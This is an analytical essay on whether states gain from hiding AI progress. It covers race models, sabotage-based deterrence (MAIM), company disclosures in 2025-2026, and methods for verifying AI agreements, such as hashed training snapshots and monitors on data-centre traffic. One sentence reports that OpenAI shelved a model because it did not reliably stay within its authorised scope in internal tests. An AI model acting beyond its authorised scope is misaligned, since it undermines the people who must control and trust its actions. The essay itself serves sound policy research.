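Computing power is the hardest thing to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. But outsiders who see the hardware may misjudge its purpose. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

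A developer can hide its best internal system more easily, because it can use a model without releasing it. Its released models show only the minimum it can do. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. Partly thanks to better algorithms, it had built the model with much less hardware than American companies used for their leading models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, so counting China's chips had evidently not prepared them.

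The pace of progress is even harder to judge from outside. A rival needs to know where a project stood at two points in time and how much of the research AI systems now do. Military use is also hard to judge. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military applications of AI are often functionally identical. A government could therefore let anyone test a model and still leave rivals unsure how its armed forces use it.

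### Leaders, followers and laggards

The most obvious reason for a leading state to hide its progress is that rivals could copy it. Soviet spying probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). Rivals can also learn from another state's success that the goal is achievable. President Eisenhower gave low priority to launching an American satellite quickly until Sputnik went up, and the United States launched its own less than four months later.

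Green and Long's reasoning about clandestine capabilities implies that the leading state should hide whatever a rival could quickly copy or counter. That would include a new training method, which a rival might adopt within weeks of hearing about it. A lead that depends on chips the rival cannot buy is safer to reveal.

A leader may also want rivals to see its progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 as displays meant to deter rivals. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that revealing a secret capability in a crisis can sometimes substitute for direct military action. Disclosure can help in bargaining too. *The IAEA Solution* models a deal in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return, so the leader must be willing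 to reveal some of what it knows.

A state close behind the leader has strong reasons to keep its progress secret. If the leader learns how narrow its lead is, it may take more risks to keep it or tighten its controls on chip exports. A state far behind that fears sabotage would instead benefit from proving how far behind it is, because that would make it a poor target. But this is hard to prove, because showing a weak model does not rule out a stronger one.

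| | Reasons to hide progress | Reasons to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | Rivals may copy it, speed up or sabotage it. | It may discourage rivals, reassure allies, attract customers and investors, or offer knowledge in return for restraint. |
| **Close follower** | The leader may cut corners to stay ahead or tighten export controls. | It may win customers from the leader, show that export controls have failed, or gain a place in negotiations. |
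| **Laggard** | Investors may leave, and stronger states may press it harder. | It may seem less worth attacking, or obtain help in return for giving up the race. |

When a company tells investors it is close to a breakthrough, foreign intelligence services often hear it too. A government that wanted to seem weaker than it was would therefore need its companies to stop publicising their progress. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that officials and company leaders can reinforce each other's signals, but that foreign officials may misread them.

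### Racing to the Precipice

Two formal models leave out most of these motives and address the narrower question of whether a race is more likely to end in disaster when the competitors know each other's capabilities. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

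A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a rival whose AI works gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is small, almost any team can win by skipping them.

Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions.

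If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose the same safety level *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/2, and winning is worth *s*, so it gains *εs*/2. But it would have won half the time anyway, and the cut makes those wins riskier, so it loses *ε*/2. The two effects balance when *s* is 1, so both teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero.

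If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes more risks. It will probably lose, so making its rare victories more dangerous does it little harm. In equilibrium, a team's safety is half its capability. The more capable team always wins, and disasters tend to happen when both teams are weak. The average risk of disaster is one in three.

If both capabilities are public, only the gap between them matters. Suppose the teams' capabilities are 1.2 and 1.0. The leader sets its safety at 0.2, which leaves it with a score of 1.0. The follower could match that only by taking no precautions, and then winning would certainly end in disaster. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the risk of disaster is five in twelve.

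| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| **1.2 and 1.0** | 40% | 80% |
| **1.8 and 0.4** | 10% | 0% |
| **Average of all pairs** | 33% | 42% |

The example also shows who would benefit from uncertainty, which Armstrong and colleagues do not examine. At an enmity of 1, the loser gets nothing and the leader's payoff equals its safety level. A leader at 1.2 facing a rival at 1.0 gets 0.6 when capabilities are private and 0.2 when they are public. A leader at 1.8 facing a rival at 0.4 gets 0.9 when they are private and 1 when they are public. So a state with a small lead would want both sides to be unsure of each other's capabilities, while a state with a large lead would want both to know them.

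A team that must choose between secrecy and openness before knowing its rival's capability would tend to prefer secrecy. A team with a capability of 2 expects a payoff of 1 if capabilities are private and 0.75 if they are public. A team with a capability of 1 or less expects the same payoff either way.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger of an AI race grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Their formulas do not always support this. In their model, µ measures how much capability matters relative to cutting corners on safety. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, the risk of disaster is 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when both capabilities are public. Cutting corners has more effect on who wins when µ is this low, so most of the risk comes from weak teams that cannot see their rivals' capabilities.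 They acknowledge this exception in their discussion but not in their summary.

### A race with luck in it

The more capable team never loses in that model. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. Two states again have capabilities between 0 and µ and choose their safety levels, and each has a performance *k*, which is its capability minus its safety. The first state wins with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)),

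where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If the first state's performance is 0.2 higher, it wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 73 per cent when *m* is 5 and 98 per cent when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

If states know each other's progress, they may now find that they are far apart and compete less hard, or that they are close and drop their precautions to win. In the main simulation, with a µ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer while *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above it.

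The reason is that states change their behaviour at different speeds as luck plays a larger part. Two equal states that can see each other's capabilities are strongly tempted to cut corners when the smallest lead wins the race. Once luck matters, cutting corners helps much less, and both quickly restore their precautions. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak states gambling that their rival is also weak. These states restore their precautions more slowly, and luck lets them win more often.

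Openness can add little danger even when luck plays no part. With the values from the simulation, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49.5 per cent whether capabilities are private or public. If µ is 2 instead, the risk is 30 per cent with private capabilities and 38 per cent with public ones.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with four historical cases. American planners believed the Soviet Union had hundreds of missiles and rushed to catch up, as the model predicts for a state that thinks it is weak and cannot verify this. Sputnik publicly revealed that the race was close and sped it up. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty know they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not race. South Africa's secret nuclear programme did not prompt any rival to compete.

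These cases fit the model only loosely. Khrushchev's claims about his missiles were false, and states in the model cannot lie. South Africa was not racing the superpowers, which already had the bomb. Learning the truth also does not always end a race. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one, but the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after Germany was clearly losing the war.

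### Which assumptions make knowledge dangerous?

In these models, knowing rivals' capabilities raises the risk only if a small lead nearly guarantees victory and the competitors care a great deal about who wins. Capability must also matter enough that two weak competitors rarely meet. Most importantly, dropping precautions must make a competitor faster. A developer whose customers will not buy an unreliable system may gain little speed by neglecting safety, so it would have less reason to drop precautions on learning that a rival is close.

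Both models also let competitors choose their level of safety only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. When they are tied, in one equilibrium both pause as long as their capabilities are not too far above a safety threshold, and race once they are well beyond it. A close race can therefore lead to restraint, whereas in the 2013 model it led only to cutting corners. But a firm that pauses only while its rival does must be able to see whether the rival has stopped, so doubt about progress would make this equilibrium hard to sustain.

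Openness doesn't guarantee a pause either. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pausing are both equilibria. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds something similar in a simpler game, in which each player either always develops safely or never does. If the maximum chance that unsafe development ends in ruin is below about 52 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both players to develop unsafely. Between 52 and 92 per cent, both may develop safely or both unsafely, depending on what each expects of the other. The effect of falling behind described in the title resembles the behaviour of weak teams in the race models.

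Competitors in the two race models cannot steal each other's work, attack each other, make a deal or control what others know. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real states may disclose information or spy, and leave this for later research. Their results therefore concern whether the world would be safer if capabilities were private. A state that liked such a world might still reveal its own strength if doing so made a rival give up.

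### A deterrent that depends on seeing

A state that is winning also has to consider that a rival may attack its project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on this threat. Their concern is superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone had it might dominate all the others, so they expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close. The rivals would start with covert interference and could escalate to cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres. If every state expects this, none should try to build superintelligence alone.

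Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully automated AI research as an activity that would justify sabotage. To apply such a rule, each side must know roughly what the other is doing, and the proposal relies on espionage at first and inspections later. It is therefore incompatible with strategic opacity about progress, but it allows ambiguity about intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threatening state need not specify exactly what would provoke it, just as American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

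False alarms are a serious problem for this kind of deterrence. Suppose that one rival project in twenty is a bid for dominance, and that intelligence services flag nine in ten of those projects and one in ten of the harmless ones. About two in three flagged projects are then harmless. Suppose also that a rival's success would do a state 100 units of harm, that launching a cyberattack would do it 2, and that the attack has an even chance of stopping the project. The state does better to attack whenever it puts the probability of a bid above 4 per cent, so it would attack every flagged project. When sabotage does the attacker little harm, the threat is easier to believe, but mistaken attacks are also more likely.

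According to AI Frontiers, the United States and China probably could not observe each other well enough. A breakthrough might come too fast for spies to report, or they might miss it because research is scattered across many laboratories. Spying to monitor a rival also looks much like spying to steal its methods. A state that expects sabotage has good reason to spread false information understating its progress.

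The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a circular argument in the proposal. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The paper also doubts that sabotage would do more than cause delay. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise expects deterrence to slow AI progress but not halt it permanently. It warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states would have only the threat of missile strikes left.

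Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state would lose about as much by stopping its own programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well continue and risk an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that a victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat they propose works by disrupting projects and needs no retaliation, so attribution matters less than it does for nuclear deterrence. They also argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted their proposal.

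They are right that the fear would exist anyway, but an explicit policy of sabotage gives the leading state another reason to hide, which makes it harder to get the visibility the policy depends on. If a rival hardened its sites and dismissed demands for transparency, Hendrycks and Khoja would take that as confirmation of its hostile intentions. But a government with a harmless AI project might refuse inspections because, like Saddam Hussein, it feared showing an enemy where to strike, especially if rivals had announced that they might bomb its data centres.

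Other strategists disagree about whether uncertainty about rivals' progress is the main danger. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Sarah Kreps argues that it is. She fears a long period in which states misjudge each other before the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means a system that can match people at a broad range of tasks. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that the speed of competition makes companies and countries neglect safety.

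In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, Kreps's two recommendations may work against each other. Transparency lowers the risk when the race is not very decisive. But states that expect rapid progress are likely to believe the race is decisive, and transparency could then make them cut corners. Karl Mueller, another contributor, lists both concealing facilities and offering transparency as ways to avert an attack. Concealment may make an attack look unlikely to succeed and transparency may make it seem unnecessary, but a state can't fully pursue both for the same project. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rely on mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats.

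### What did companies reveal in 2025 and 2026?

Israel's government controls both its weapons and the information about them. In AI, companies hold much of the information and publish or withhold it for their own reasons, so their decisions are poor evidence of what their governments want.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on OpenAI's own scale. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, and the version for the general public refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI disclosed a dangerous capability while restricting its use, which is almost the reverse of opacity.

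An unreleased model leaves rivals with more doubt about its capabilities. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Foreign governments now know that a newer system exists but cannot test it. The reported motive was safety, and the doubt was a side effect.

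On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). A checked proof is hard information, because anyone can confirm that the theorem follows without access to the model or knowledge of how OpenAI trained it. The manuscripts do not show how much computing power the work took or how often the model failed, and OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors. A government could do much the same to prove its country's strength without giving away its methods. OpenAI did not need a strategic reason to publish, since it also has customers and investors to impress.

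Chinese companies have revealed more about the models they release, because many publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run and test it. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026) reports Xiaomi's claim that its new model scored 46.3 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the leading American model, scored 58 that month. These scores cover only released models. AI Frontiers considers Chinese laboratories harder to infiltrate than Western ones and notes that Chinese firms must assist their government when it asks. A foreign analyst can therefore examine the published model and still not know whether a better one exists.

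None of these decisions shows a government practising strategic opacity. Better evidence would be an official instruction to keep a capability quiet, or a repeated refusal to answer a question that the government could help to settle. There would also have to be some sign that the government meant to create doubt abroad, since governments also keep secrets to protect trade or out of habit. Secrecy may also fail to leave rivals in doubt, as when the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project while most of the US Congress did not know of it.

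### When developers do not know their own strength

A state with a nuclear weapon knows fairly well what it has, but AI developers are often unsure what their models can do. *Refining MAIM* observes that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding flaws in software. A model's abilities can also grow after its main training, when developers refine it further or connect it to new tools.

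Even a finished model is hard to measure. The research group METR estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measuring a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. In June it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it did not consider robust.

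*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) explains that the ARC Prize Foundation gave the model two scores on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models, but both are genuine. A company looking for customers could therefore quote the higher score, and a government afraid of sabotage the lower, without lying.

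This matters for deterrence. If two governments had agreed to treat a score of 80 per cent on such a test as grounds for sabotage, Astra would have scored both above and below that threshold on the day of its release. A government could also promise in good faith that no laboratory in its country had crossed the threshold, then learn from its own engineers that an old model had done so with a better harness.

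The theories of Milgrom, Sobel, Slantchev, and Baliga and Sjöström all assume that a party knows its own strength when it decides how much to reveal. If some states don't know their own strength, rivals can no longer infer weakness from silence. A weak state can then stay silent and pass for one that cannot measure its strength, much as a state with something to hide can pass for one that cannot prove its innocence.

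In the race models, teams are safest when they do not know even their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this position, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat it as an extreme case, because real states usually have some idea of how to build what they want. However, the models assume that even teams ignorant of their capabilities know exactly how safe they are. A real developer that underestimates its system may choose precautions suited to a weaker one. If it believes its safety level is 1 and the true figure is 0.7, it runs a 30 per cent risk of disaster while thinking that it runs none.

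A government can withhold test results, the size of its data centres or the existence of a model, but it cannot withhold information about abilities that its own developers have yet to discover. A rival might still suspect that it is hiding something, as American officials did when Iraq could not account for weapons it had already destroyed.

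## What can be verified if states want to stay opaque?

An agreement to limit AI would require each government to prove something about its projects, even if it would rather keep rivals in doubt. A state could do both only if it could prove one fact without revealing the rest. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because monitoring that is good enough to catch cheating may also expose the monitored state to attack or copying. They call this the transparency-security trade-off.

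### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much?

Arms races are expensive, and states could in principle save the money by negotiating the same political outcome. Fear of secret cheating seems to explain why they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman ask why states don't address this fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like, which can prove that a state isn't arming.

In one model, state B can arm, and state A can respond with war or by arming too. They can instead make a deal in which B doesn't arm and A gives it better terms in their disputes. A relies on its own intelligence gathering unless B opens itself to monitoring. Openness makes cheating easier to detect, but it may also improve A's chances in a war. For example, an inspector looking for banned weapons at a military base may also learn how to attack the base.

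B keeps the deal if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. Arming costs *k* and succeeds in any one period with probability *λ*, and success leaves B better off by *G* than punishment by A would. The left-hand side is what B puts at risk. *S* is the most that A can offer for compliance. B loses *S* if the attempt succeeds, because the model assumes that finished weapons become known. B also loses *S* if the attempt fails and A detects it, which happens with probability *τ*. The discount factor *δ* is less than 1.

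The faster B could arm, or the more its new weapons would matter, the closer the monitoring has to be. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban because a few hidden weapons would make less difference.

There is also an upper limit on monitoring. If A learns too much, it will do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal, and it cannot credibly promise to ignore what it has learned. B knows this, so it refuses monitoring that would reveal too much. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, inspections encourage arming because of the same inability to promise restraint.

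A hypothetical example shows how the two limits interact, though it simplifies the model by treating exposure as a direct loss to the monitored state. Suppose that a state gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 40 if it is caught. With a detection rate of *d*, its average gain from cheating is 10(1 − *d*) − 40*d*, which falls to zero when *d* is 20 per cent. Suppose also that the state loses 50*d*² from exposure and gains 6 from the agreement. The loss from exposure then exceeds the gain from the agreement once *d* passes about 35 per cent. Detection rates between 20 and about 35 per cent therefore satisfy both limits.

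If the loss from exposure is 200*d*² instead, the safe limit falls to about 17 per cent. That is too low to deter cheating, so no agreement is possible. The table shows two further changes.

| Change to the example | Detection that inspections must provide | Detection that they can safely provide | Is an agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 20% | 35% | Yes |
| **Exposure costs 200*d*²** | 20% | 17% | No |
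| **Undetected cheating gains 30 instead of 10** | 43% | 35% | No |
| **Exposure costs 200*d*², but satellites already catch 10%** | 10% | 17% | Yes |

Agreements never require perfect monitoring, so a state can often join one while keeping much of its secrecy. If satellites alone caught 20 per cent of violations, the state would not have to admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal, and it leaves the state as opaque as before. An open deal requires the state's cooperation.

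Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring revealed nothing that would be useful in a conflict, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. They show in an appendix that their main results hold when both states can arm.

### Warships, missiles and Iraq

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but not their armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so the Washington and London naval treaties did not include inspections. The British Admiralty expected to hear of any new battleship "from one source or another". Aircraft and armies were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers, and conscription gave countries a reserve of soldiers that could not be counted under a treaty.

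Inspections could have checked limits on land and air forces, as Allied supervisors had done in defeated Germany. Britain refused inspections because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and it wanted to hide this from France as well as from possible enemies. It had promised to help defend France against a German attack, and inspectors would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

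During the Cold War, talks about freezing the number of strategic missiles failed in 1964, but the later Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced an agreement. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which had become good enough to count missile silos. That is plausible, but the Soviet arsenal had also grown much closer in size to the American one by then, which gave both sides a new reason to negotiate.

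The treaty that eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles is better evidence, because the weapons were the same in both rounds of negotiation. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers that could evade satellites, so both sides needed inspections. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept the proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed intrusive inspections with access to only one production facility, and the two countries reached a deal.

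Soviet leaders had also changed their minds, concluding that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide bureaucratic waste and incompetence, and that exposure would hardly affect the balance of power. This supports the theory, but it also shows that officials may describe an embarrassment as a security risk. Much of Coe and Vaynman's evidence is what officials said about the risks, so it may overstate the danger of inspections.

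Their third case is Iraq, where inspections that could find hidden weapons could also help Saddam Hussein's enemies find him. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors could have watched every suspicious site in the country at modest cost, and that Iraq would have let them, and avoided the war, if the inspections had not put Saddam at risk. They cite the work of the Iraq Survey Group as evidence that such inspections were practicable, but that group operated under an American occupation. They also assume that proof of disarmament would have satisfied the United States, although Madeleine Albright said in 1997 that it would not be enough to end sanctions.

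The three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries, which shows how much was at stake but not how much of that spending the trade-off caused. The evidence best supports the narrower claim that states have agreed most readily to limits they could check from a distance or through a few controlled inspections.

### Resources, activities and capabilities

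For AI, the severity of the trade-off depends on what an agreement limits. It could limit resources (such as chips, electrical power and data centres), activities (above all the training of new models) or capabilities (what the models can do). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes a similar division, with separate chapters on locating chips, confirming that known chips are not running a large training job, and checking that the results of model tests are authentic.

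| | What a check would establish | What a rival would learn | What would stay in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Resources** | How many chips a state has, and where | Its capacity to train and run models, and possible targets | What it uses the chips for and how good its models are |
| **Activities** | Whether a training run took place as declared | The scale and timing of its projects | How capable the finished model is |
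| **Capabilities** | Whether a model passes or fails an agreed test | The answer to the question that opacity is meant to leave open | Methods, data, and abilities that the test does not cover |

Checks on resources would remove the least opacity, since rivals can already estimate much of what these checks would reveal. They would still matter to a state that feared sabotage, because a complete list of its sites would show rivals what to target. Checks on activities would reveal more, because a rival that knew when each large training run began and how much computing power the run used could estimate the state's pace of progress.

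Checks on capabilities would remove the most opacity, but they depend on the quality of the test, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same puzzles showed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat the design of good tests as a separate, unsolved problem. They point out that even a perfect test is little use to an inspector who cannot run it without seeing the model, or who does not know the model exists.

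An agreement on resources would be the easiest to check and the easiest for an opaque state to accept, but rivals would learn the least from it about that state's capabilities. It would limit capability only indirectly, by limiting what the state can train.

### What can outsiders already see?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, building permits and company statements. AI chips produce so much heat that most large sites need cooling equipment outside the building, and analysts can identify its type and count the units and fans. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how they use these details to calculate the site's cooling capacity, and then the power available to the computers. They calculate the number of chips from that power and the type of chip the owner probably uses.

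A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two fans each, which implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Other estimates are rougher. Epoch AI expects four in five of its figures for computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its first estimate for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin was an implausible 1.5 gigawatts, because the analysts had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another.

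The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia supplies 170 megawatts to its computers. If the usual margin applies, the true figure is probably between about 120 and 240 megawatts. The site's chips have the computing power of roughly 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common unit of comparison. Analysts judged that three of its buildings were in operation, partly because coloured streaks in the satellite images showed that the cooling fans were turning. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the site has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world.

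A government can hardly conceal that it has a large AI data centre, or whether the site's capacity is nearer to 100 megawatts or 1,000. The number of chips is less certain. For the Horinger site, Epoch AI infers which Huawei chips are used and relies on a report that about 76 per cent of the racks are full. Actual power use is also lower than capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the data centres it tracks use 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average.

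None of this shows what the computers are doing. American cloud companies rent chips to AI developers under arrangements that are often secret, so Epoch AI sometimes cannot tell who uses a site, let alone whether the user is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Epoch AI's database is also incomplete. On 3 December 2026, the sites in it held an estimated 46 per cent of global AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the sites are in the United States, where local governments publish permits and companies announce their plans. Such public information therefore helps China monitor the United States more than the reverse. Intelligence agencies can presumably estimate both countries' capacity more accurately than Epoch AI, but they do not publish their error margins.

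### Answering one question and hiding the rest

A well-designed check can reduce the exposure per unit of detection. In the example, this would lower the 200 back towards 50. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty relied on a sensor at the factory open to inspection, which could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted missiles made there.

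Nuclear warheads are harder to verify without revealing secrets. An inspector can confirm that an object is a warhead by measuring its radiation, but a full measurement would also reveal details of the design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, compares it with an agreed standard and shows the inspector only a green or red light. But both sides have to trust the device. The owner fears it will leak the measurement, and the inspector fears someone has rigged it to show green.

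Researchers have proposed something similar for AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises a scheme by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, which relies on a mathematical function called a hash. A hash turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint. Any change to the file produces a different string, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. Combined with details from later proposals, the scheme works as follows:

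1. While a model is training, software built into the chips regularly saves a snapshot of its weights and computes a hash of each snapshot.
2. The developer hands over the hashes. It has now committed itself to a record of the training run without revealing what is in it.
3. Inspectors choose some stretches of the run at random. They do so only after the developer has committed itself, so it cannot know in advance which ones they will choose.
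4. The developer supplies the snapshots, data and code for those stretches to a computing facility that both sides trust.
5. The facility confirms that the material matches the hashes, repeats the training from one snapshot to the next, and compares the results. It tells the inspectors only whether they agree.

The comparison in the last step has to allow for small differences, because two computers may round numbers differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version for companies that rent AI services. It therefore accepts recomputed numbers within a set tolerance, but requires hashes to match exactly to show that nobody has altered the record.

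Sampling makes the scheme practical because inspectors don't have to repeat the whole run. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them at random, they find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, however many records there are in total. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks would detect misreporting with 96 per cent confidence if one record in a thousand were false. Deterring cheating may take far fewer checks. In the earlier example, a detection rate of 20 per cent was enough, and 23 checks would achieve that if one record in a hundred were false.

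A sample can test only the record the developer supplied. To show that a data centre did no other work, inspectors also need some account of everything that went in and out. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device on the cables connecting the data centre to the outside world. It would compute hashes of all the traffic and send only these to the inspectors, who could later ask the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility. The operator could monitor the line to the inspectors to confirm that it carried only hashes. The design needs no processor that both sides must trust, which removes one weakness of the information barrier.

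The device is meant to keep the results of undeclared work from leaving the data centre. It would not stop the work itself, and it depends on someone physically monitoring the site. It is only a design so far, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

Random sampling does not protect secrets by itself. *OVIG* (2026) describes a method in which a committee checks randomly chosen intervals of a training run, but the method does not keep the data private during a dispute. A customer and a supplier may accept that. Two rival governments would also need a trusted facility, which both would have to guard and neither could own.

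Even a perfect information barrier has to reveal the result of the inspection. It could confirm that an object is a warhead without showing its design, but that confirmation would still end Israel's refusal to acknowledge its weapons. Similarly, a state could prove that it had trained no AI model above an agreed size while keeping its methods secret. But a state that wanted to hide the size of its best model would find no such check acceptable, because either a pass or a fail would reveal information about that size.

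### What works now, and what is only a proposal?

Baker and colleagues give the fullest account of the available methods. They divide verification into four parts: confirming that a developer trained its declared models as it claims, confirming that these models meet the rules, accounting for all the work done at known data centres, and making sure there are no hidden ones. They cover only activities that occupy thousands of advanced chips for several months. A verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a government that wanted to cheat would do so where it was least likely to be caught.

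| Method | What it could check | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| **Satellite images and public records** | Large sites and their approximate power | In use, but only as a supplement to other methods |
| **Intelligence, interviews with staff, and whistleblowers** | Possibly all four parts | Available with little preparation, but nobody knows how effective they would be |
| **Security features inside chips** | What code and models the chips have run | Some versions are common, but not ones that rival states could rely on |
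| **Devices that monitor traffic between chips** | Whether a data centre ran only its declared work | Proposed, with the analysis of the traffic still unsolved |
| **Power sensors combined with recomputation** | Whether declared work accounts for the power used | Proposed; it needs new sensors and trusted facilities |

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, three technical and three that rely on people. A determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every difficulty they identify, but nobody has yet tested most of these answers against a capable opponent. Their working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been formally peer-reviewed when it appeared.

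The hardest problem may be trusting the hardware. A chip that reports on its own activities is useful only if the inspecting state trusts the company that designed it and the factory that made it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which found that no single technique could give enough assurance about a chip against a highly capable adversary. They designed their device to avoid this problem. Baker and colleagues favour external monitors partly because states could add them to chips already in use.

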